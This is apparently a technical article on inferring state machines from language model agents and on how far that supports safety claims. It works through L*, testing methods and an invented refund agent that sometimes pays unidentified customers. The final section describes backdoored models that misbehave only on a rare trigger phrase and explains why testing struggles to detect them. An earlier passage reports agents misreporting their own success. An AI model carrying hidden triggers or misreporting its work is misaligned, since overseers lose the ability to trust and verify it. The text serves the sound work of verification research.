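# Inferring state machines from language model agents: methods, and limits as safety evidence

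## What it means to learn a state machine from behaviour

A state machine describes a system by a finite set of states and the rules for moving between them. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and pushing through locks it again. Automata learning infers such a machine from how a system responds to inputs, without looking at its code. Its oldest methods date from the 1950s. Researchers have recently applied automata learning to language model agents, programs in which a large language model works through a task in steps, calling tools and exchanging messages.

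Anyone judging whether a language model agent is safe starts from recorded runs, most of them long and full of text. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attacks a deliberately vulnerable computer. From one run, an analyst can see that the attack succeeded and which command made it possible, but not whether the attack always works, which observations influence the agent's actions, or why the agent issued one more exploratory command when it already had what it needed. A small state machine learned from 20 runs helped answer the first two of these questions. It could not explain the extra command, because it captures regularities across runs, not the reasons for them.

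An assessor can read such a machine directly. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built machines from twelve public collections of agent runs. Each machine had between 7 and 43 states, few enough to draw. The assessor can also give the machine to a model checker, a program that takes a machine and a stated property ("the agent never pays an unidentified customer") and works out whether the machine can violate it, or with what probability. Model checkers need a formal model, and Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024), in *Active model learning of stochastic reactive systems (extended version)*, point out that such a model is often missing or out of date. The machine can also run beside the live agent as a monitor that raises an alarm when the agent's steps become improbable. Cho and colleagues tried such a monitor on a coding agent, and it tended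 to give failing runs higher alarm scores than passing ones before the runs had ended.

### The agent as a random policy

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. At each step, the harness gives the model its full context of instructions, earlier messages and earlier tool results. The model produces a probability distribution over possible next outputs, and the harness samples one. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to the context for the next step. If it is a message, the harness appends the user's reply. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes the same loop, in which each new observation is added to the history used for the next decision.

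The agent has a policy π : H → Δ(A), where H is the set of possible histories, A the set of actions, and Δ(A) the set of probability distributions over A. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this definition and adds that a language model agent's actions consist mainly of natural-language tokens, the word fragments in which the model writes. So the policy depends on the whole history, including its exact wording, and the same history can lead to different actions. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that two draws from the policy may produce sequences that differ in meaning as well as in phrasing.

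A state machine that summarises an agent therefore has to summarise a distribution over runs. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as a control program with some memory and a random policy that picks among the actions the program permits. The agent and its environment together determine the probability of every finite trace, where a trace is the recorded sequence of steps in one run.

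The steps in raw traces can vary endlessly, but a learner needs a finite alphabet, a fixed set of symbols for recording those steps. The abstraction function maps each concrete step to a symbol, or each concrete situation to an abstract state. Cho and colleagues mostly use the tool's name for a tool call, and otherwise a label for the sender and type of a message, which gives them 6 to 42 symbols per collection. The choice of abstraction matters because the learner treats steps with the same symbol as identical.

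### The refund agent

The worked example from here on is an invented customer-service agent. Its customers can either supply identification, written i, or request a refund, written r. "My blender broke, give me my money back" and "Refund, please" are both written r. The agent can acknowledge the identification ("ok"), refuse, or pay. The hazard is that the agent pays a customer who hasn't supplied identification.

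In the deterministic version the agent refuses an unidentified customer twice and pays on the third request. It pays an identified customer at once, and after any payment it goes on paying. Three states suffice:

| State | On input i | On input r |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ok, go to Ready to pay | refuse, go to Refused once |
| Refused once | ok, go to Ready to pay | refuse, go to Ready to pay |
| Ready to pay | ok, stay | pay, stay |

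In the random version, the number of earlier refusals has no effect. Each time an unidentified customer makes a request, there is a 0.70 probability that the agent refuses and the customer asks again, a 0.28 probability that the agent refuses and the customer then supplies identification, and a 0.02 probability that the agent pays without identification. The hazard cannot occur once the customer has supplied identification.

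### Kinds of machine

The simplest state machine is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) defines a DFA as having an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a transition function that fixes the next state for every state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. The DFA reads a sequence one symbol at a time and accepts the sequence if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state. For example, a DFA might have two states, "no identification yet", where it starts, and "identified", which is the only accepting state. The symbol i moves it to "identified", where it stays, and the symbol r never changes its state. This DFA accepts exactly the sequences that contain at least one i.

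A Mealy machine is a deterministic machine that also gives an output for each input. The table above is one.

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) represents random behaviour by giving each state a probability distribution over the next symbol. The current state and that symbol together determine the next state. A PDFA for the random refund agent could have a state "request pending" in which the next symbol is "refuse" with probability 0.98 and "pay" with probability 0.02. "Refuse" would lead to a state in which the next symbol is r with probability about 0.71 (0.70 divided by 0.98) or i with probability about 0.29. The word "deterministic" can mislead, because automata theorists use it to mean that the state and symbol fix the next state, and many thoroughly random processes meet that definition (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999, *Computational Mechanics*).

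A Markov chain is a set of states in which the probability of each next state is fixed and depends only on the current state. As a Markov chain, the random refund agent has three states: "unidentified request", "identified" and "paid without identification". At each step from "unidentified request", the agent stays in that state with probability 0.70, moves to "identified" with probability 0.28 and moves to "paid without identification" with probability 0.02.

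A Markov decision process leaves some of the choices open. In each state somebody picks an input, and only then do fixed probabilities decide what happens. Muškardin and colleagues illustrate it with a faulty coffee machine: the user decides whether to insert a coin or press the button, and after a coin the button yields coffee with probability 0.9 and nothing with 0.1. (Much writing on agents casts the parts the other way round, with the agent choosing and the environment supplying the chance. Here the agent supplies the chance.)

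For the refund agent, the Markov chain's probabilities of 0.70 and 0.28 depend on both the agent's behaviour and the customers', so the chain describes the agent together with one particular population of customers. A decision process includes only the agent's own probabilities, 0.98 for refusal and 0.02 for payment, and leaves open what the customer does next. An assessor can therefore use it to ask how likely the hazard becomes with the least favourable customer. Koohestani and colleagues make the same distinction, using a Markov chain when the environment's probabilities are known and a decision process when its choices are open.

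### States as classes of histories

A learner has to construct states such as "Refused once" from behaviour, because they cannot be found by looking inside a language model agent. The idea that makes this possible goes back to John Myhill and Anil Nerode in 1957. Two histories belong to the same state if the system behaves the same after both, whatever happens next. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a DFA exists exactly when this rule sorts the histories into finitely many classes, and the smallest DFA has one state per class.

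The deterministic refund agent shows how this works with four histories: the empty one, r, rr and i. Given one more request, the agent refuses after the empty history and after r, and pays after rr and after i, which sorts the histories into two groups. Given two more requests, it refuses both after the empty history, but after r it refuses the first and pays the second, so these two histories belong to different classes. After rr and after i it pays both times, and longer continuations never separate these two. Longer histories add no new class, so there are three classes, which are the three rows of the table.

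The learned machine alone is not enough to find the hazard. The histories rr and i lead to the same state because the agent treats both customers alike from then on, but payment is proper after i and hazardous after rr. A state keeps only the parts of the past that still affect the agent's future behaviour. To find the hazard, an assessor has to run the two-room automaton from the previous section alongside the learned machine and look for the combination of "Ready to pay" and "no identification yet", which the input rr reaches.

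Some behaviours have infinitely many classes. Merrill's example is the set of strings made of some number of a's followed by equally many b's. A machine that recognises these strings has to count the a's, and there is no upper limit on the count. An agent that paid exactly one refund for each identification it had received would pose the same problem. For deterministic agents, *realizability for finite state reactive agents* states that finitely many states suffice if and only if the agent produces one output per input, each output depends only on the inputs so far, and the behaviour requires only finite memory. Koohestani and colleagues prove a related result for random agents. If the harness keeps everything that can influence later decisions in a memory of fixed size, and the abstraction preserves the distinctions that matter for control, then a finite automaton can generate exactly the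 possible abstract traces. An agent whose context grows with every step does not obviously meet the requirement of fixed-size memory.

When a system's behaviour is probabilistic, "behaves the same" has to mean "has the same probabilities". Shalizi and Crutchfield group histories that give the same distribution over all futures into classes called causal states. They prove that no other set of states predicts better, and that any set which predicts equally well is at least as complex. Splitting histories by the distribution of the next symbol, then of the next two, and so on, also produces these classes. Muškardin and colleagues adapt the definition to systems with inputs by treating two traces as equivalent if every continuation produces the same distribution of outputs. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, apply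 it to language models, which they define as functions from strings to distributions over the next symbol. When the number of classes is finite, a PDFA with one state per class reproduces the language model, except for any differences in probability that the chosen definition of "same" ignores.

### What a faithful summary preserves

A learned state machine may be faithful to an agent in one sense but badly unfaithful in another.

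The weakest general requirement is that the machine and the agent allow the same sequences, regardless of how often each sequence occurs. A refund agent that pays unidentified customers 2% of the time and one that pays them 80% of the time allow the same sequences. A machine that meets only this requirement can therefore be used to show that the hazard is possible, but not how often to expect it.

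A stricter requirement is that every sequence has the same probability in both machines. For systems with inputs, Muškardin and colleagues call two machines equivalent only if their output distributions agree after every test sequence. Samples cannot establish exact agreement, so their learner applies statistical tests and treats two histories as alike when the tests find no difference. Samples cannot establish that a fitted Markov chain is exactly right either. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) calls such a chain "an estimate plus evidence", where the evidence includes a test of how far back the dependence reaches and an analysis of uncertainty.

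Practical methods can't establish that two distributions are exactly equal, so they use coarser comparisons, which can hide a rare hazard. Carrasco and colleagues list several. One divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and treats two distributions as the same if each symbol's probabilities fall in the same interval. With ten intervals, an agent that refuses unidentified requests with probability 0.98 and pays with probability 0.02 counts as the same as an agent that always refuses. Comparing only the most probable symbol also fails to distinguish them, since both agents most probably refuse. Adding the requirement that the same symbols have non-zero probability does distinguish them, and Carrasco and colleagues mention earlier work that used such combinations. This extra condition seems to me nearly indispensable for safety purposes, though it helps only if someone has observed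 the rare payment.

Often an assessor needs less than either of these. If the only question is how likely the agent is to pay without identification, the machine can be wrong about everything else. The three-square board leaves out greetings, apologies and database lookups, and still gives the right answer for the random refund agent. Errors also differ in their consequences. Koohestani and colleagues warn that a coarse abstraction can introduce behaviour that no real run exhibits, which leads to false alarms. But if a machine allows everything the agent can do, even if it also allows more, and never reaches the hazard, then the agent never reaches it either. A machine built from a limited set of runs doesn't provide that guarantee, because it may lack a path that the agent has, which can lead to false reassurance. Cho and colleagues claim only to recover an automaton of the observed traces,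 not the one that generated them.

### Reading logs or asking questions

In passive learning, the learner works only from a fixed set of recorded traces. Logs of real use are often plentiful and show what customers actually do, but they omit anything those customers never tried. For example, if no unidentified customer in the deterministic refund agent's logs asked three times, a machine that always refuses unidentified customers fits those logs perfectly. Logs also don't list impossible sequences, so they provide only positive examples. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that positive examples alone are not enough to identify every regular language (a set of sequences that a finite automaton can recognise).

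In active learning the learner chooses the inputs. An assessor, or a program acting for one, plays the customer in a test environment and can send r three times in a row just to see what happens. The classic formulation has two kinds of question. A membership query asks about one input sequence; for a machine with outputs, the answer is the output that the system gives. An equivalence query puts forward a hypothesis, the machine that the learner currently proposes, and asks whether it is correct. The answer is either "yes" or a counterexample, an input sequence on which hypothesis and system disagree. For the machine that refuses for ever, rrr is a counterexample. (In the tests of Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, the language model is itself the learner and has to identify a hidden automaton, whereas here it is part of the system under study.)

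Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* learns any DFA using these two kinds of question. An assessor can easily make membership queries of an agent by typing inputs and recording the outputs. Equivalence queries are not possible because nobody has the agent's true machine to compare a hypothesis with, so the assessor has to use a set of tests instead.

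## Learning a deterministic machine by asking questions: the L* algorithm

L* turns the Myhill–Nerode rule into a procedure. It cannot test every continuation of a history, so it starts with a few short ones. It treats two histories as equivalent until some continuation produces different outputs after them, and it adds longer continuations only when a wrong prediction shows that they are needed to tell histories apart.

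### The observation table

The learner keeps the agent's answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix, an input sequence that brings the agent to some point in a conversation. Each column belongs to a suffix, an input sequence to try from that point on. To fill a cell, the learner resets the agent, sends the prefix and then the suffix, and writes down the agent's output to the last input. That is one membership query. (Angluin's original version learns DFAs, so its cells hold only "yes" or "no".)

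The prefixes in the upper part of the table are the candidate states. Those in the lower part are upper prefixes extended by a single input, and they show where the transitions lead. Muškardin and colleagues also require the upper part to contain every beginning of each of its prefixes, and the columns to contain every ending of each suffix.

Before the learner can read a machine off the table, the table must be closed and consistent, two properties that Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues (2024) define formally in _An L* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages_. The table is closed if every lower row equals some upper row. If a lower row matches no upper row, a transition leads to a state that the machine lacks, and the learner moves that row to the upper part. The table is consistent if, whenever two upper prefixes have equal rows, adding the same input to both gives equal rows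 again. If the new rows differ, a single state would need two different transitions for that input, so the learner adds a suffix that separates the two prefixes. This suffix is that input followed by the suffix in whose column the new rows differ.

A closed and consistent table yields a hypothesis with one state for each distinct upper row. The row of the empty prefix is the start state. From the row of a prefix p, the input a leads to the row of pa, and the cell in column a gives the output. The learner submits this hypothesis as an equivalence query and stops if the answer is "yes". If the answer is a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to the upper part, fills in the new cells and checks the table again.

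### Learning the refund agent

For the deterministic refund agent, the learner starts with the empty prefix in the upper part, the prefixes i and r in the lower part, and the suffixes i and r. After the prefix i the agent pays on request, which it doesn't do after the empty prefix, so the table isn't closed. The learner moves i up and adds its extensions, ii and ir:

| Prefix | Part | Suffix i | Suffix r |
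|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | upper | ok | refuse |
| i | upper | ok | pay |
| r | lower | ok | refuse |
| ii | lower | ok | pay |
| ir | lower | ok | pay |

This table is closed and consistent, and filling it took ten membership queries. The hypothesis has two states. In the start state, the agent refuses a request and stays there, because the row of r equals the row of the empty prefix. Only identification leads to the state in which the agent pays, so no unidentified customer ever gets a refund in this machine. Every entry in the table is correct, and a model checker would confirm that the machine is safe, but the real agent can give a refund to an unidentified customer.

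The equivalence query brings the error to light with the counterexample rrr. The hypothesis predicts three refusals, and the agent pays on the third request. The learner adds r, rr and rrr to the upper part and finds that the table is no longer consistent. The empty prefix and r have equal rows, but one more request turns them into r and rr, and after these the agent answers a request differently: it refuses after r and pays after rr. The new suffix is therefore r followed by r, or rr:

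| Prefixes | Part | Suffix i | Suffix r | Suffix rr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | upper | ok | refuse | refuse |
| r | upper | ok | refuse | pay |
| i, rr, rrr | upper | ok | pay | pay |
| ii, ir, ri, rri, rrri, rrrr | lower | ok | pay | pay |

The upper part now has three distinct rows, which correspond to Start, Refused once and Ready to pay. The table is closed and consistent again, and this time the answer to the equivalence query is "yes".

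The prefixes i and rr have identical rows, so they share the state Ready to pay. As before, the assessor can't see the hazard from that state alone and has to look for a path, such as rrr, that reaches a payment without an i. This extra check is unnecessary if the test environment records a payment to an unidentified customer as a separate output symbol. The futures after i and rr would then differ, L* would return four states, and the hazard would appear on a single transition.

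### The guarantee and the number of queries

If the system is a deterministic finite-state machine and every answer is correct, L* always stops and returns the smallest machine that behaves like the system. When two rows of the table differ, the system reacts differently to some continuation of the two prefixes, so the prefixes lead to different states. The table can therefore never have more distinct rows than the smallest machine has states. Each counterexample also adds at least one state to the hypothesis. Pasti and colleagues prove the step behind this for a generalised version of L*, which attaches weights such as probabilities to sequences. They show that any machine that fits the table but isn't equivalent to the hypothesis has at least one more state than the hypothesis. The hypothesis therefore gains states until it has as many as the smallest machine, and L* then stops.

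If the smallest machine has n states, the learner needs at most n equivalence queries. In Angluin's version, each counterexample can add up to m upper rows, where m is the length of the longest counterexample. With k input symbols, the number of cells therefore grows in proportion to k·m·n² in the worst case.

Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later found that one well-chosen suffix can replace all those rows. Their method replaces the beginning of the counterexample with the prefix of the state that the hypothesis reaches after those inputs. In the two-state hypothesis for the refund agent, the first r leads back to the start, whose prefix is empty, so rrr becomes rr. The agent's last output then changes from "pay" to "refuse". This change shows that r and the empty prefix belong to different states, and that the remaining inputs, rr, are the suffix that separates them. The learner adds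 one row and one column. Over the whole run, it needs answers to 18 different input sequences, compared with 28 for Angluin's version.

Binary search takes about log₂ m queries to find where the output changes in a counterexample of length m. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove that this version learns a DFA with n states and k inputs using at most n²(1 + k) + n log₂ m membership queries, where m is the length of the longest counterexample. With 20 states, 10 inputs and counterexamples of up to 50 steps, that is about 4,500 queries, while trying every input sequence of length six would take a million.

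The saving depends on the counterexamples. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, considers machines that accept exactly one sequence of length n, built from two symbols. Such a machine has n + 2 states, but a learner whose equivalence queries return "no" without a counterexample may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries to find the sequence. For a sequence of 20 symbols, that is 1,048,575 queries for a machine with 22 states. An agent that misbehaves only after one particular long series of messages is a machine of this kind. Membership queries alone are unlikely to find the series, so finding it depends largely on the tests that replace equivalence queries in practice.

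### Later algorithms and successes in industry

Later algorithms reach the same machine with fewer or shorter queries. *The TTT Algorithm* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014) replaces the table with a store that holds no redundant observations. This helps most when counterexamples are long, such as those a monitor picks up after days of operation. Moerman and Fedotov tried combinations of learning and testing algorithms on many protocols, control programs and circuits, and found that TTT sent on average 3.9 times fewer input symbols than L*.

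*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduced L#, which looks for proof that states differ, whereas L* looks for equal rows. L# keeps all observations in a tree whose branches are the input sequences tried so far. Two points in the tree are "apart" if the same inputs have produced different outputs from each. Points that are all apart from one another must be different states of the hidden machine, and later observations cannot change that. A neighbouring point that is apart from every known state becomes a new state. If it is apart from all but one, the learner provisionally treats it as that state.

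An input that separates two known histories also helps to classify a new one. In the refund agent, a request separates the empty history (refuse) from the history i (pay). Whatever the agent outputs to a request after a third history, that history must differ from at least one of the two. L# can also choose each input based on the outputs so far, which reduced the number of queries in practice. In the worst case, the number of queries still grows as kn² + n log m, as it does for the best earlier algorithms. Both TTT and L# still need counterexamples and a system that always gives the same answer to the same query.

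Engineers have used these methods most successfully on systems that meet those conditions. Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll learned state machines from nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and found new security flaws in three of them. One Java implementation had an unexpected second path to the exchange of application data, which an attacker could use to read and alter data that both sides treated as secure. This flaw has the same form as the refund agent's hazard, a permitted action at the end of a path that skips a required step. The machines had only 6 to 16 states, so the researchers could see the extra path in a diagram.

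Georg Chalupar and colleagues built a Lego robot to press the keys of a smartcard reader for internet banking. The four-state machine they learned revealed a security flaw, which was absent from the three-state machine they learned from the next version. Other researchers learned models of bank cards using 855 to 1,696 queries per card. Engineers at Philips learned one machine from an old control program for medical equipment and another from its replacement. By comparing the two machines, they found faults in both programs before installing the replacement.

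### Asking, observing and training compared

*Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) compares one method that learns by asking questions with two that learn from recorded data. All three were tested on deterministic machines from SYNTCOMP, a competition for programs that construct controllers from specifications. The method that asks questions was L*, with random walks in place of equivalence queries. The other two were RPNI, a passive algorithm that merges states, and a state-space model, a kind of neural network whose internal state is a list of numbers. RPNI received between 5,000 and 30,000 recorded traces of 20 steps, and the state-space model was trained on 9,000 such traces.

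| Method | Benchmarks reproduced perfectly |
|---|---|
| L* (active) | 77.3% |
| RPNI (passive) | 56.0% |
| State-space model (gradient training) | 33.3% |

The averages don't show how much results differed between benchmarks. On collector_v1, L* reached 100% with 4,484 queries, while the machine RPNI built from 25,000 traces got 0.3% of its test traces right. On evasion, RPNI succeeded with 5,000 traces and L* failed. Fishell and colleagues counted L* trials that ran out of time as failures, so L*'s score partly reflects the computing budget. The number of queries ranged from under 1,000 to more than a million.

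Fishell and colleagues conclude that the neural models needed orders of magnitude more data. But their total of 8.1 million samples for a typical neural model counts the same 9,000 traces again on every pass, so the gap in distinct traces is much smaller. They also evaluated the two kinds of model differently, judging an automaton by whether the original system accepted 1,000 traces that the automaton generated, and a neural model by whether it predicted every output in each held-out trace.

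For anyone who wants to inspect the learned model, a separate result on the benchmark collector_v2 matters more. The neural model predicted all test traces perfectly, but its internal states didn't match the true machine's states cleanly enough for an assessor to read them as a machine. Their agreement was 0.414 on a standard measure for comparing groupings, where 0 means chance and 1 a perfect match.

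L* had an important advantage in the comparison, because the true automaton answered all its questions without noise. Fishell and colleagues acknowledge that real applications aren't like this. Their figures support active learning for deterministic systems that answer reliably, which language model agents seldom are.

### Assumptions that an agent breaks

L* assumes the learner can reset the system before every query. A new conversation clears the language model's context, but it doesn't reverse a refund, delete a note in the customer's file or clear any memory that the harness carries over. Unless the assessor undoes all of these changes, the answer to one query depends on the queries before it. Roland Groz and colleagues developed an algorithm that works without resets. According to Vaandrager and colleagues, its performance can differ hugely between machines of similar size and structure.

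L* also runs each query only once and treats the answer as final, which fails when an agent answers at random. Muškardin and colleagues observe that most research on active learning also assumes determinism, and that abstraction often makes a system look non-deterministic. For example, if r covers both a polite request and a threat to call a lawyer, and the agent pays only after the threat, then the query r has two different answers even though the agent is deterministic.

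The alphabet has to be finite, and preferably small, since the number of queries grows with the number of inputs. But customers can type anything, so the assessor needs a translator, a program that turns r into a message and turns the agent's reply back into "refuse" or "pay". LearnLib, an open-source library of learning algorithms (Frohme, Howar and Steffen, *LearnLib*, 2025), can refine an input alphabet during learning. It groups inputs that seem to have the same effect and adds others only when needed.

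Some replies, such as "Let me look into that for you", fit no symbol because they are neither a refusal nor a payment. *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with a language model as the teacher, answering questions about which sequences of moves a written task description allows. The model was often unsure and made up an answer. Letting it reply "unsure" led to better automata, but only with a different learning algorithm, because L* can't handle that reply. The paper's L* runs counted "unsure" as "no". An assessor who counts every evasive reply as a refusal is making the same kind of guess, and L* keeps any wrong guess in its table.

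### Can anyone afford the queries?

The bounds above look modest by the standards of computer science, but they would worry a company with a live agent. A learner that opened 4,500 conversations with a production refund agent would tie up the service, fill the records with invented customers and trigger a real payout whenever it found the hazard. Frohme and colleagues note that even with ordinary software, the bottleneck is typically the system's response speed. A language model agent responds far more slowly than a protocol implementation.

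The usual reply is that the assessor doesn't have to question the production agent and can run the same language model and harness against simulated tools instead. A script restores the database after each conversation, and a program simulates the customer. Frohme and colleagues describe how to speed up learning with a cache, so that the learner never sends the same query twice, and with several copies of the system that answer in parallel. If each of the 4,500 conversations has ten turns and each turn takes five seconds, one copy of the agent would need about 62 hours and fifty copies about 75 minutes.

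This answers the objection for a deterministic agent with a small alphabet, provided that the simulated tools and customers resemble the real ones closely enough. The reply is weaker for an agent whose answers vary randomly, because the learner has to repeat each question many times. A cache that always returns the first answer would also hide the variation that the assessor wants to measure.

When even simulation is impractical, a few recorded runs can still yield a useful model. In *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) built one from three successful runs of an agent that operates a code editor, without querying the agent. Their method merges the runs and keeps the states that every path to success must pass through. It correctly classified all 25 further runs as passing or failing, while the agent's own reports of success or failure were right 82.2% of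 the time. The test was small and used one deliberately created fault.

If such a model were built from three example runs of the refund agent in which the customer supplied identification before the agent paid, it would treat identification as an essential step. It would flag the run rrr only after a customer had asked three times and been paid. L* can find that path before any customer does, if its equivalence tests include three requests in a row.

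## Checking a learned machine by testing

L* found the refund agent's hazard because somebody answered its equivalence query with the counterexample rrr. Nobody can answer that query for a real agent, so in practice a testing program takes that person's place. It runs a set of input sequences on both the hypothesis and the agent, and returns the first sequence on which their outputs differ. If it finds none, the learner stops. How much the assessor can trust the machine depends on how the program chose its sequences.

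### The W-method

The W-method, which Tsun Chow published in 1978, can prove a hypothesis correct, provided that the assessor knows the system has at most k more states than the hypothesis. *Exploiting structure in counterexamples to speed up equivalence checking* (Catshoek, 2021) describes the three parts of each test. The first is an input sequence that leads to one of the hypothesis's states. The second is an arbitrary stretch of inputs, and the method tries every such stretch up to a fixed length. The third is a sequence from a characterising set, which contains, for any two states of the hypothesis, a sequence that produces different outputs from each.

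The proof holds for a Mealy machine only if the middle stretch runs to k + 1 inputs. The opening sequences and the suffixes together confirm that the hypothesis's states are also distinct in the real system. At most k states then remain undiscovered, and each is within k inputs of a known state. One more input tries every transition out of every state, and the suffix checks where each transition leads.

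In the two-state hypothesis for the refund agent, the empty sequence and i lead to the two states, and the suffix r distinguishes them. An assessor who assumes that the agent has no extra states runs five tests: r, rr, ir, iir and irr. The unsafe agent passes all five. Allowing for one extra state raises the number of tests to eleven, including rrr.

The number of tests grows with the number of inputs raised to the power k, where k is the number of extra states the tests allow for. With ten inputs, allowing for six extra states takes about a million times as many tests as allowing for none. If a hypothesis has 20 states and one suffix is enough to tell them all apart, the assessor needs 220 tests for k = 0 and about 222 million for k = 6. If fifty copies of the agent together finish one test conversation per second, the smaller set would take less than four minutes and the larger would take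 seven years.

For a language model agent, nobody knows k. It was also unknown for the programs Catshoek studied from the RERS challenge, a competition for tools that analyse deliberately obfuscated software. Catshoek replaced the bound with a chosen search depth, which gives up the guarantee. Catshoek also reduced the number of tests by never extending a sequence that the program had rejected as invalid, since a rejected input left the program's state unchanged. On one program this cut the tests from 627,660 to 19,542 and still found all 61 states. With an agent, the same shortcut could miss the hazard, because the refund agent's refusals look like rejected inputs but each one brings it closer to paying.

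### Searching where errors are likely

Testing can also start from errors already found. Catshoek noticed that the counterexamples from one program resembled each other, with long repetitions of the same input and small variations. A new search procedure therefore duplicated or deleted inputs in old counterexamples and spliced pieces of two together, then fell back on the W-method if none of the results was a new counterexample. In equal time, it found up to 26 times as many states as the W-method alone, but the gain depended on the program. In one-hour runs, it found 2,999 states on one program where the W-method found 221, while on two others both found the same number.

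Records of ordinary use are another source of tests. Catshoek describes a study at ASML, a maker of chip-manufacturing machines, in which researchers compared each hypothesis with execution logs before testing it systematically. In some of the software, an early choice affected behaviour many steps later, beyond the depth that a systematic search could practically reach, but these sequences often occurred in normal use. Companies that run agents usually have such logs too, and checking a hypothesis against them requires no new conversations.

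A fuzzer feeds a program mutated inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code, so it needs access to that code. In Catshoek's experiments, one fuzzer found every reachable error state in three training programs within minutes. But a machine learned from the fuzzer's saved inputs alone lacked states that the W-method found, probably because an input can lead to a new state without executing any new code. In the 2020 competition, two months of fuzzing reached 248 of the 255 reachable error states. Catshoek chose not to report the states that the fuzzer never reached as unreachable, because that would have been a guess. An assessor whose tests never produce an improper payment would likewise be guessing if they reported that the agent can't make one.

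Fuzzing also carries over only partly to agents. The harness is ordinary code, so a fuzzer can measure which parts of it an input reaches. But a language model runs much the same code whatever the customer types, so code coverage reveals little about the model's behaviour.

### What clean random tests guarantee

Random testing needs no bound on the number of states. The assessor chooses a distribution over input sequences, draws tests from it independently and compares outputs. Suppose the hypothesis and the agent disagree on at least a fraction ε of the sequences that this distribution produces. One test then misses the disagreement with probability at most 1 − ε, and N tests all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). Setting e^(−εN) equal to δ gives

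N = ln(1/δ) / ε.

After that many clean tests, the assessor can state with confidence 1 − δ that the disagreement rate is below ε. The same calculation works without any learned machine if the assessor counts improper payments instead of disagreements. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, which gives these figures:

| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible | Failures still possible in a million runs |
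|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Thirty clean runs are therefore weak evidence. If unidentified customers made 30 requests to the random refund agent, which improperly pays 2% of such requests, it would refuse all 30 with probability 0.55.

A learner usually submits several hypotheses, and each could pass by luck. If it submits 20, the assessor can divide the 5% risk of error among them, which raises the number of tests per hypothesis from about 3,000 to 6,000 for a disagreement rate of 0.1%. The number of tests only doubles because it depends on the logarithm of δ, but bounding a disagreement rate ten times smaller takes ten times as many tests.

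The bound holds only for the distribution from which the assessor drew the tests. With the two inputs i and r, one in eight random sequences of three inputs is rrr, so random testing finds the refund agent's hazard almost at once. With 50 inputs, the proportion falls to one in 125,000. Among real customers, the proportion depends on how many ask three times without identifying themselves, and neither figure measures that.

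### Errors that clean test sets missed

A neural network can make no errors on a test set and still misclassify other inputs. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applied L* to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, their internal state, after each symbol. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training sequences or 2,000 test sequences. Within seconds, the extraction method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net", and soon afterwards it found that the network also accepted "2hs.net". Random sampling for 400 seconds found no counterexample beyond one that the researchers had supplied at the start.

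These errors don't contradict the bound, since 2,000 clean tests still allow an error rate of 0.15%. The method found them quickly because it used the network's internal states. It divided the possible internal states into a few regions and treated each region as a state of a second, rough automaton. Wherever this automaton and the L* hypothesis disagreed about a sequence, the method checked the network's own output. If the hypothesis was wrong, the sequence became a counterexample for L*. Otherwise the regions were too coarse, and the method split one of them. Every counterexample was therefore genuine, but agreement between the two automata didn't prove that either matched the network.

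Random sampling did especially badly on the task of recognizing strings of letters and brackets in which every bracket has a partner. Almost all random strings break this rule, so a machine that rejects nearly everything agrees with the network on nearly every random test. L* learned to handle brackets nested two or three deep with random sampling, and eight deep with the network's internal states. An agent that almost always refuses poses the same difficulty, because a machine that always refuses will pass almost any random test.

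The technique doesn't transfer directly to language model agents. A recurrent network's internal state has a fixed length, whereas an agent's context grows, and an assessor who reaches the model through a company's interface can't see its internal states. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, extracted automata from recurrent networks as black boxes, but those networks had learned formal languages, which are far simpler than customer service.

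Finding errors also doesn't guarantee a useful machine. For the email network, L* had built a 134-state automaton after 178 seconds, but it did hardly better than chance on the training data. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

### Rare triggers

All these methods struggle with an agent that behaves well until it receives one particular input. Such behaviour can arise by accident or by design. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as an instruction, learned in training, to perform the attacker's chosen action when a certain trigger phrase appears.

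If the trigger consists of 12 symbols from an alphabet of 50, there are 50¹², or about 2.4 × 10²⁰, candidates. Trying them all at a million tests per second would take nearly eight million years. The W-method would have to allow for about a dozen extra states, which would require a similar number of tests or more. Three million random tests without a failure would correctly show that fewer than about one in a million random sequences fail, but would not show whether the trigger exists.

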